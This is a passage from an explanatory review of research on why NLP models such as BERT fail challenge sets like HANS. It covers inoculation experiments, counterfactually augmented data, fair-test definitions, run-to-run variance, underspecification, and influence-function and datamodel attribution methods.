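The gain also spread to other constructions, as the missed connection hypothesis predicts. But accuracy fell where the shortcut gives the right answer, so the model had partly just become less willing to answer "entailment". Averaging the two kinds of pair corrects for this. The table gives the results for the largest set:

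| HANS construction | Shortcut wrong, before → after | Shortcut right, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
| Relative clause | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| Conjunction | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 73.5% |
| Passive | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |

A typical relative-clause pair has the premise "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and the hypothesis "The banker called the tourists". The 20-point gain in the average is considerable, given that the added examples were made only by swapping subjects and objects. Two controls also suggest that the model learned about grammar. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels had no reliable effect. Adding 1,215 passive sentences, all labeled as not entailed, raised accuracy only to 39% on examples where the overlap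 shortcut gives the wrong answer, so having more examples with that label can't explain the rise to 73%.

Passives are the exception. Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining gave BERT a poor grasp of them, which would fit the representational inadequacy hypothesis. The added data may also have contributed, because a model could learn from the swapped sentences that two nouns in reverse order mean "not entailed". This rule fails on passives, because "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors" even though the nouns are reversed. The rule can't be all the model learned, since it doesn't explain the relative-clause pair, where the banker and the tourists appear in the same order in both sentences.

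The improvement was also much smaller for the other two shortcuts that HANS tests. Accuracy rose from 5% to 23% on examples where the subsequence shortcut gives the wrong answer, and from 13% to 18% on examples where the constituent shortcut does. A missed connection therefore explains a good part of BERT's failure on HANS, but not all of it.

### Harder logic problems and longer multiplications

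Researchers can vary the difficulty of generated logic problems and still be certain of the labels. In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) gave models lists of sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Some carpenter is not a dentist", and asked whether all the sentences on a list could be true together. An automated theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, supplied the labels.

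The researchers used five sets of sentence forms, from simple statements to ones with relative clauses or verbs. They trained three pretrained models, including RoBERTa, on 60,000 problems for each set. Average accuracy on new problems was between 74% and 94%. On the longest lists tested, which were longer than any in training, accuracy was 13 points lower for one set of forms and at most 7 points lower for the others.

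This looks like good generalization, but the longer lists were hardly more difficult. On average, a proof that a list contradicts itself used 3.5 of its sentences when the list was short and 3.6 when it was long. Schlegel and colleagues therefore sorted the contradictory lists by the length of the proof, calling those with at most 12 lines easy and those with at least 42 lines hard. These are the averages over the five sets:

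| Contradictory lists used in training | Accuracy on easy lists | Accuracy on hard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random mixture, mostly easy | 93% | 68% |
| Proofs of at least 22 lines | 59% | 92% |

The second row shows that the difficulty of the problems does not fully explain the result in the first row, because a model that had learned to reason through long proofs should not have trouble with short ones. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models learned the typical structure of the proofs in their training data. They draw the same conclusion from a version of RoBERTa trained on specially constructed chains of statements. It scored 96% on a test that included longer chains, but only 54%, little better than guessing, on random problems with the same sentence forms.

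Experiments on multiplication found a similar result with much more training data. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, nearly every one up to a certain size. The model was almost perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Neither training it to write out every step of long multiplication nor continuing for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, helped with larger problems.

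Some of GPT-3's partial successes came from shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit is strongly related to their first digits, so a model can get both digits right without doing the whole calculation. GPT-3 also tended to be right when the intermediate calculations had appeared in its training data. When it multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from that training run, 82.3% of its correct final answers came after at least one error in its written steps.

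These results belong to 2023, and they don't set a limit for current models. Dziri and colleagues do offer a mathematical argument that errors accumulate in any model of this general kind. In its simplest form, if a model makes an error with probability ε at each of n independent steps, then

probability that every step is right = (1 − ε)ⁿ

A model that errs on 1% of steps gets through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and one that errs on 0.01% does so 99% of the time. The formula predicts failure on long enough problems, but for a more accurate model those problems can be much longer. The argument also assumes that a model seldom recovers from a mistake, which need not be true if the model checks its work. A model that can use a calculator avoids most of the steps. The experiment is still a good example of a misleading repair, because testing only on held-out problems of familiar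 sizes would have suggested that GPT-3 had learned to multiply.

### Training on edits that change the answer

If a repair doesn't extend beyond the challenge set because the added examples are too uniform, people could write more varied ones. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to change existing examples just enough to give them a different label. A worker might turn a favorable review of a film about Atlantis into a negative one by writing that its hidden world "is supposed to be fantastic". Counterfactually augmented data consists of these edited examples and the originals. The edits leave most of the text unchanged, so an irrelevant word such as "romantic" appears in both positive and negative reviews and stops predicting the label.

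Training on edited film reviews also improved accuracy on other kinds of text. Compared with fine-tuning BERT on 3,400 original reviews, fine-tuning it on 1,700 originals and 1,700 edited reviews raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

They also collected edits for NLI, but for that task they tested BERT only on SNLI and on further edits of the same kind. With the training set fixed at 8,300 pairs, including edits raised accuracy on pairs with an edited premise from 44.6% to 64.6% but lowered accuracy on SNLI itself from 77.8% to 73.5%. The gain on edited pairs could have come from the model learning what the workers' edits look like.

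*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) uses MultiNLI to test models trained on this data. RoBERTa did no better when trained on the 8,300 original and edited pairs than on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Both training sets gave better results than the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits helped, but no more than the same number of ordinary examples. On the negation stress test, RoBERTa did worse with the edits than with either of the other training sets. The edited data was also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample.

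Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how well-made edits can do harm. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza. The hypothesis "two children are eating something" is an entailment, and a worker makes it a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, as an irrelevant word would, so the model learns to ignore it. It will then miss a later contradiction in which "three" replaces "two". Using a simple linear model, Joshi and He show that training on edits that cover too few of the relevant features can be worse than training without edits.

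To check this on real data, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, half of them originals and half edits of one type:

| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

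Training on either type of edit helped with new edits of the same type but worked less well than training on ordinary data for the other types. A model trained only on insertions gained more than 4 points on insertions but lost 14 on negation, so testing it only on insertions would have missed the loss. When the researchers included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MultiNLI rose.

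This harm doesn't always occur. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on edits that replace words also improved accuracy on the four other types of edit tested. On questions where the edit changed a quantity, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.8%.

Joshi and He attribute the poor results on negation to the workers' edits. The edits were meant to break up misleading correlations, but they strengthened the one between negation words and contradiction.

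### Changing one property at a time

These experiments suggest a procedure for checking a repair:

1. List the properties that should not affect the skill, such as vocabulary, sentence structure, the range of numbers, the type of edit and the length of the reasoning.
2. Choose a fine-tuning sample and a matched test that has new examples but the same properties.
3. For each property, build another test that changes only that property. Check that the change matters, since a longer list of sentences may be no harder.
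4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the sample and another on the same number of ordinary examples. The second copy shows how much of the gain comes from extra training alone.
5. Where the first copy fails a changed test, fine-tune a third copy on a sample of the same size that includes the changed property, and test it on new examples.
6. Repeat with several random seeds, and report accuracy for each label separately, along with the score on the original test set.

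The results for each property then support different conclusions:

| Matched test | Changed test | Changed test after training includes the property | Best-supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Not needed | The repair does not depend on this property, which strengthens the case for a dataset weakness |
| High | Low | High | The model can learn these cases, but the first sample was too narrow |
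| High | Low | Low | A model weakness is more likely, once the tester has ruled out wrong labels and poor training settings |
| Low | Low | Low | There is no repair to explain, and the tester should try more examples and another model |

Datives in complex sentences fit the second row. The numerical results may fit it too, but to check, a tester would have to add numbers from 60 to 79 to the training sample and then test the model on unseen pairs from that range. Otherwise the model could succeed by memorizing a second set of pairs.

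If accuracy rises for one label and falls for another, the tester should average the two before using the table, as the results on passives show. The tester also needs the ordinary examples in step 4, because without them the edited SNLI data would have looked like a success on MultiNLI just for doing better than the originals alone.

A model can pass all these tests and still fail when two properties change together. It may handle new numbers in simple sentences and familiar numbers in complex ones, but not new numbers in complex sentences. Testing every combination is rarely practical, so testers have to choose the ones most likely to occur in use.

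## Whether the training data contained enough evidence

After training on numbers from 30 to 49, BERT could not reliably compare numbers from 60 to 79. Rozen and colleagues attributed this failure to the model, but none of their training examples showed that 70 is more than 65. A failure is evidence of a model weakness only if the training data determined the right answer. Researchers can check this exactly for artificial tasks, but for ordinary language they have to estimate it, usually by changing the number of helpful examples and seeing when the model's behavior changes.

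### A definition of a fair test

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, describe a task as a tree of small functions, each of which takes the outputs of the functions below it. They call training data fair if a very simple learner can solve the task perfectly after seeing it. This learner knows the shape of the tree and memorizes each function as a lookup table. It is certain to succeed if the data meets the following condition and also gives the output of every function, not only the final answer:

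for every function g and every input (d₁, …, dₘ) that g can receive, some training example applies g to (d₁, …, dₘ)

Their smallest example uses the values true (T) and false (F). The symbol ¬ reverses a value and ε leaves it unchanged. A statement A ⇒ B is false only when A is true and B is false. This gives eight possible sentences, four for training and four for testing:

| Set | Sentence | Value of the right-hand side | Value of the sentence |
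|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T ⇒ εF | F | F |
| Training | T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Training | F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
| Training | F ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | T ⇒ ¬T | F | F |
| Test | T ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ εF | F | T |

The training sentences apply ¬ and ε to both truth values, and ⇒ to all four combinations of them. The learner can therefore solve T ⇒ ¬T without having seen it, because it can learn from the third sentence that ¬T is F and from the first that T ⇒ F is F.

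Leaving out F ⇒ ¬T would make half of the test unfair, because the training data would then not show the value of ¬T, which is needed for the first test sentence, or of F ⇒ F, which is needed for the last. The intermediate values also matter, because a learner that saw only the final column could infer that a sentence is false whenever it starts with T and contains ε. This rule fits all four training sentences but fails on the first two test sentences.

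### Standard networks on fair data

Geiger and colleagues then built fair data for NLI. Their sentences combine two quantifiers ("every", "some", "no" or "not every") with nouns, a verb, and optional adjectives, adverbs and negation. For instance, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". More than 10²⁶ such pairs are possible. They chose 500,000 for the training set, so as to meet the condition with as little repetition as possible, and 10,000 others for the test set. Each training pair also came with the correct relation between its matching phrases, such as "happily kicks" and "kicks".

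The lookup-table learner solved the task perfectly. The neural networks, averaged over five runs, did not:

| Network | How it processes the two sentences | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | Averages the words of each sentence | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| LSTM encoder | Reads each sentence in order | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| TreeNN | Follows each sentence's grammar separately | 67.0% | 53.7% |
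| Attention LSTM | Reads in order and compares words across sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | Combines both sentences along one shared tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | Does the same with a more elaborate combining function | 99.9% | 90.3% |

Guessing would score about 33%. Geiger and colleagues blame the design of the four standard networks. Three of them compress each sentence into a single list of numbers before comparing the sentences, and the fourth can match words but can't go on to compare larger and larger phrases. Making the networks larger did not help.

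But the lookup-table learner and the two best-performing networks were given, in advance, the tree that joins the two sentences. The other four networks had the same examples without that tree. The experiment shows that these four could not discover the structure, which is a model weakness only if a learner ought to discover it. Fairness always depends on what the learner already assumes, because any finite set of examples is consistent with many rules.

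Nobody can apply the full definition to MultiNLI, because there is no agreed list of the functions that make up an English sentence's meaning, the dataset labels only whole pairs, and many answers depend on knowledge of the world. The definition can still help identify clearly unfair tests. Geiger and colleagues identify two earlier studies of logical inference that withheld entire patterns of reasoning from training, so a model had no examples of how certain quantifiers interact. Rozen and colleagues' test on numbers from 60 to 79 has the same problem if only the fine-tuning data counts. But BERT's pretraining data also contained many numbers, and no one has established how much BERT could have learned about their order from it.

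### When two rules fit the same examples

Most training sets for language contain some evidence against a shortcut, so the practical question is how much a model needs. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured this by training models on sentences that fit both a surface rule and a linguistic one. They then replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. In one of their 20 tasks, the linguistic rule is that the main verb ends in "ing", and the surface rule is that the sentence contains "the":

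| Kind of example | Sentence | Main verb in "ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | 1 |
| Ambiguous | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | 0 |
| Disambiguating | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | yes | no | 1 |
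| Disambiguating | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | no | yes | 0 |

Unlike in Liu and colleagues' procedure, the helpful examples were present from the start of fine-tuning. The test sentences came from different templates, and the two rules always conflicted in them.

The models were versions of RoBERTa that had pretrained on different amounts of text. The more text a model had seen, the fewer disambiguating examples it needed:

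| Words of pretraining text | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often at 0%, but not consistently |

With 10,000 training examples, 0.1% is only 10 sentences. Warstadt and colleagues also checked that the models could learn each rule when it was the only one that fit. Most could do so almost perfectly, even with little pretraining, and the researchers left out the cases where they couldn't. The models with less pretraining therefore had the linguistic information but did not use it when an easier rule was available, much as the missed connection hypothesis proposes for BERT. (The researchers also considered smaller networks for smaller amounts of text, so network size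 may explain part of the trend.)

The result also depended on the surface rule. Most models ignored sentence length even without any disambiguating examples but readily used capitalization, so a single figure for "enough evidence" would hide these differences.

### Predicting how much evidence a model needs

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict such differences from two quantities. One is the share of training examples that contradict the shortcut:

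counterexample rate = examples with the shortcut's feature but not the real one ÷ all training examples

The other is how easily the model can extract each feature from its input. They measure this by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who has the inputs. A classifier trains on a first block of examples, its predictions serve to encode the labels in the next block, and the process repeats with more training data each time. A label to which the classifier gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. That is one bit at 50% and 0.014 bits at 99%, so the total stays small for a feature that the classifier learns quickly. The comparison between the two features is a ratio:

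relative extractability = MDL(shortcut feature) ÷ MDL(real feature)

A ratio above 1 means that the real feature is the easier one to extract.

They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, in which the shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the real rule was that the sequence contained a 1, the ratio was 1.26 and a counterexample rate of 0.1% removed all errors. When the rule was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of its training data.

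Next they tested 20 pairs of features in English sentences, which BERT and other pretrained models had to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one pair, the real feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut is that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, while the same sentence with "wounds" has only the shortcut. For each pair, the researchers found the lowest counterexample rate at which a model became almost perfect. This rate tended to be lower when the real feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

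Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes this. Their measure is also close to what it predicts. In the English experiments, they estimated the MDL of the real feature by training the same model to separate examples that have both features from examples that have only the shortcut. A model that learns this distinction quickly will naturally need fewer such examples in the main task. The measure is still useful for planning an experiment because it can indicate that a few hundred challenge examples are unlikely to be enough.

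### The few counterexamples in MultiNLI

These experiments controlled the number of counterexamples from the start. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, instead took existing datasets and removed counterexamples. In MultiNLI they found 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. (The paper that introduced HANS counted 261, presumably because it matched words more strictly.)

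The researchers averaged results over five runs. On HANS as a whole, where guessing scores 50%, BERT scored 62.5%, a larger BERT 71.4% and the largest RoBERTa 77.1%. A BERT network without pretraining scored 49.9%. The researchers sorted MultiNLI's non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop.

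The pretrained models' advantage on HANS depended on examples in MultiNLI that most people would have overlooked. Pretraining helped the models learn more from these examples, but it could not replace them.

The length of fine-tuning mattered too. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data leveled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on high-overlap, non-entailed pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. The stopping rule in Liu and colleagues' procedure may therefore end training before the model has learned from the rarest training examples.

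The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on what it has to learn from them. Tu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the task of deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The training data contained 247 pairs that used the same words in a different order and had different meanings. On PAWS, a challenge set of such pairs, pretrained models scored only 36% to 43%. To compare PAWS with HANS, the researchers trained models directly on 11,990 examples from each. The models soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

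PAWS sentences are longer than HANS sentences, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2, and their grammar is more complex. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because HANS comes from a few templates that a model can learn quickly. Even so, a model's recovery on one challenge set after a few examples is weak evidence of how many it will need on another.

### A hundred runs of the same model

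If the evidence in a dataset is weak, the rule a model learns from it may depend on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the classification layer.

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. On HANS pairs where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, they scored anywhere from 5% to 55%. The ranges for the five constructions in this category were:

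| Construction, with "not entailed" as the correct label | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Earlier studies reported conflicting scores of 16% and 55% for this size of BERT, and both lie within the range of these 100 runs. Chien and Kalita's larger BERT scored well above that range, so its size probably did make a difference.

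Some variation between runs can come from the test set rather than the models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT on MRPC, a dataset of paraphrases. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21, so most of the apparent difference between runs came from the particular examples in the test. By contrast, the 5,000 pairs in the overlap category of HANS would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points by chance alone. The actual figure was 12, which means the runs really had learned different things.

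McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. A later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, as described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that the runs that did well on the overlap pairs and the runs that failed are in separate low-loss regions of parameter space.

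With a standard deviation of 12 points, the score from a single run can be far from the average. The average of n runs has a standard error of 12 ÷ √n, or about 3 points for the 15 runs that Min and colleagues used. To distinguish two training methods whose true averages differ by 10 points, a researcher would need roughly 12 runs of each, if both vary this much and the difference has to exceed two standard errors. In an inoculation experiment, the researcher has to repeat the original training as well as the last stage, because repetitions of the last stage alone would all start from the same model.

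### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue that underspecification is common. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but may behave differently on other data.

One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. In a population of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. The disease spreads at rate β and people stay infectious for D days on average:

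dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D ≈ (β − 1/D)I while almost everyone is susceptible

Early case numbers determine only the difference β − 1/D. This is 0.2 a day both when β is 0.4 and D is 5 and when β is 0.3 and D is 10, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But if nothing interrupts the epidemic, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues give a pair of forecasts whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Telling such versions apart would take a different kind of evidence, such as a study of how long patients remain infectious, rather than more accurate records of early cases.

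They contrast failures from underspecification with structural failures, in which the best model for the training data has to use the misleading cue. One example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the doctors' judgment and may carry information that the picture lacks, so a model that ignored them would score worse on such data. Structural failures should appear in every training run, whereas failures from underspecification should vary between runs.

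D'Amour and colleagues tested for this variation in NLI by pretraining a large BERT five times and fine-tuning each copy 20 times on MultiNLI. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the familiar genres but varied much more on HANS and most of Naik and colleagues' stress tests. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar scores, so pretraining contributed to the variation as well as fine-tuning.

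The rank correlation between a model's MultiNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, so choosing the run with the best MultiNLI score would not reliably improve the HANS score. For the spelling-error test, the correlation was about 0.4. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly unrelated. For example, a run that did well on HANS was no more likely to do well on inputs with irrelevant negation. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes one trained model, not its architecture or learning algorithm.

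### Two repairs for the same failure

Liu and colleagues ask whether a failure comes from the dataset or the model, but sometimes it comes from the combination of a model and the amount of evidence in its training data. Changing either would then fix it. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, a model pretrained on 100 million words usually kept to the surface rule when 0.3% of its training examples were disambiguating. Raising that share to 1% changed the outcome, but so did pretraining on a billion words with the share still at 0.3%, so the failure could look like a weakness of either the dataset or the model, depending on which change was tried.

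The cause of a failure is clear at the extremes. The dataset is at fault if it leaves the answer open for any reasonable learner, whereas a network that ignores word order, as Decomposable Attention does, cannot learn from any dataset to tell who called whom. Between these extremes, the useful result of an inoculation experiment is the number of examples a particular model needed and the spread between runs. A diagnosis of "dataset weakness" after 100 examples may not hold for a model with less pretraining.

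The spread in scores also helps in choosing a remedy. BERT's runs did equally well on MultiNLI whether they scored 5% or 55% on the overlap pairs, so the shortcut was not necessary for a high score. Because MultiNLI did little to determine which rule the model learned, a small number of added counterexamples may be enough to do so. But if the misleading cue improves the original score, as the ink marks would, training will keep favoring it until someone removes the cue or adds enough counterexamples that relying on it no longer helps.

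Passives don't clearly fit either description. All 100 runs failed on them, as they would in a structural failure, but all 100 also started from the same pretrained BERT and could share a gap in what it learned during pretraining. Fine-tuning the same BERT another hundred times would not distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would have to change the pretraining or how the training data treats passives.

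## Tracing a failure to individual training examples

When a few added counterexamples repair a model, the researcher learns that the training data was at fault, but not which examples led the model to learn the wrong rule. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Unlike word statistics such as PMI, which describe a whole dataset, it explains one prediction at a time.

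The direct way to measure an example's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for every pair in MultiNLI would take 392,702 training runs, and several times as many to average out the effect of the random seed. Researchers therefore estimate the effects and check the estimates by retraining on a few altered datasets.

### Estimating the effect of a deletion

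Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics. An influence function estimates what would happen if one training example counted slightly more or less. It uses these symbols:

- z₁, …, zₙ are the n training examples, and z is the one under study.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, and θ̂ for the values they have after training.
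- L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures the model's error on z.
- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of that loss, or how fast it changes as each parameter changes.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves around θ̂.

The derivation has five steps:

1. Training finds the θ̂ that minimizes the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). The gradient of the average loss is zero there.
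2. Give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The parameters move by a small amount Δ.
3. The gradient of the new total must be zero at the new minimum. Close to θ̂, the gradient of the average loss is about HΔ, so HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0. This gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Every example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then move by about (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
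5. Multiply this movement by the gradient of the loss on the failed input, z_test:

change in loss on z_test after deleting z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If the result is negative, deleting z should reduce the error, so z contributed to the failure.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and predicts θ for every input, with the loss ½(θ − z)². Its training data consists of nine 2s and one 12. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ is 3, and H is 1. The correct answer for the failed input is 1, which gives a loss of ½(3 − 1)² = 2 and a gradient of 3 − 1 = 2. The gradient for the training example 12 is 3 − 12 = −9, so the estimated effect of deleting it is (1/10) × 2 × (−9) = −1.8. In this case the true effects are easy to calculate as well:

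| Example deleted | Change in θ, estimated | Change in θ, actual | Change in loss, estimated | Change in loss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| One of the 2s | +0.1 | +0.11 | +0.2 | +0.23 |

The formula correctly attributes most of the error to the 12. Its estimated sizes are slightly off because it treats a complete deletion as a tiny change in weight.

In a model with many parameters, the Hessian also accounts for the other training examples, so an example has more influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction that hardly affects the loss on the rest of the data. A search for similar examples would not measure this effect.

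A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, far too many to compute for a large network. Koh and Liang approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the failed input's gradient, and combine it with the gradient of each training example. For a network that classified images of digits, they deleted each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and continued training. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. But this network had only 2,616 parameters, and the theory assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of a large network.

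### The examples behind predictions on HANS

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied the method to BERT in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 pairs from MultiNLI, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label, and the model reached 84.6% accuracy. Even with this small training set, computing influence scores for one test input took about ten minutes on one GPU.

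They first checked the scores by retraining. For each test example, they deleted a tenth of the training data and measured how the model's confidence in its original prediction changed, averaging over five random seeds:

| Tenth of the training data deleted | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|
| Examples that most supported the prediction | −11.6% |
| Examples that most opposed it | +2.0% |
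| Examples with influence closest to zero | +1.0% |
| Random examples | +0.1% |

The scores clearly identified a group of supporting examples. The evidence for the opposing examples is weaker, since deleting them had only a slightly larger effect than deleting examples with almost no influence.

Han and colleagues examined 30 HANS pairs that covered all of its templates. In one, "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager", and BERT answered correctly. The training examples that most strongly supported this answer included a sentence paired with an exact copy of itself, and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price". The sentences in each pair share words, but neither pair involves the passive. The researchers suspect that the model relied on word overlap and had not learned how active and passive sentences correspond. This would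 also explain why McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs almost always labeled passive pairs as entailment, even when the first sentence didn't entail the second.

To measure this pattern, they fitted a quadratic curve to the training pairs' word overlap as a function of their influence. A large positive coefficient on the squared term means that overlap is greatest among the pairs with the strongest influence in either direction. This coefficient averaged 3.28 × 10⁻³ for HANS pairs that the model classified as entailed and 3.30 × 10⁻³ for those it classified as not entailed, but only 0.65 × 10⁻³ for 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs. They conclude that the model relied less on overlap for ordinary examples.

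Han and colleagues also negated the hypothesis in each entailed HANS pair. The coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 × 10⁻³ to 0.53 × 10⁻³, while the coefficient for negation words rose from −1.13 × 10⁻³ to 0.27 × 10⁻³. They interpret this as two cues competing to determine the answer.

These coefficients are weak evidence of a shortcut. Every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so training pairs with high overlap may be influential simply because they resemble the test pair. The coefficient was also the same whichever answer the model gave, so it doesn't show that overlap determined the answer. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a cue could appear in the most influential examples without the model using it. Tu and colleagues' experiment is more convincing on this point because they removed high-overlap pairs and retrained.

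### Learning the effects from many training runs

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, avoid the assumptions behind influence functions by training a very large number of models. Each model sees a different random part of the training data, and the researchers record its output on the input they want to explain. They then fit a linear formula that predicts this output from the examples that were present:

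predicted output after training on subset S′ = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ for every example i in S′

The weight wᵢ is the estimated contribution of example i. The fitting procedure favors weights of zero, because a prediction probably depends on only a small part of the data.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models, each on a random half of these photographs. A machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 of these small models a day, so training them all would take one such machine about a week. The same models can be used for every test image.

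The predictions were very accurate. When the researchers deleted chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 training images and retrained, the actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the predicted ones. For a fifth of the test images they checked, deleting fewer than 40 training images made the average model misclassify the test image. The best of the other methods they tried needed more than 600 deletions to do the same. Changing labels was more damaging than deleting images. About half of the test images needed up to 250 deletions before they were misclassified, but half needed only 35 changed labels.

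Datamodels describe the average result of many training runs. Because BERT's runs differed so much on HANS, this average is useful for diagnosing problems in the data, but it can't explain a failure specific to one run.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, tried to get similar results from far fewer models. Their method has five steps:

1. Approximate the trained network by a model that is linear in its parameters. Each example's gradient then acts as its list of features.
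2. Shorten the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which roughly preserves how similar they are to one another.
3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of deleting one example from a simple linear classifier.
4. Average the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Set the smallest scores to zero.

Leaving out the last two steps, the score is:

score of example i = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

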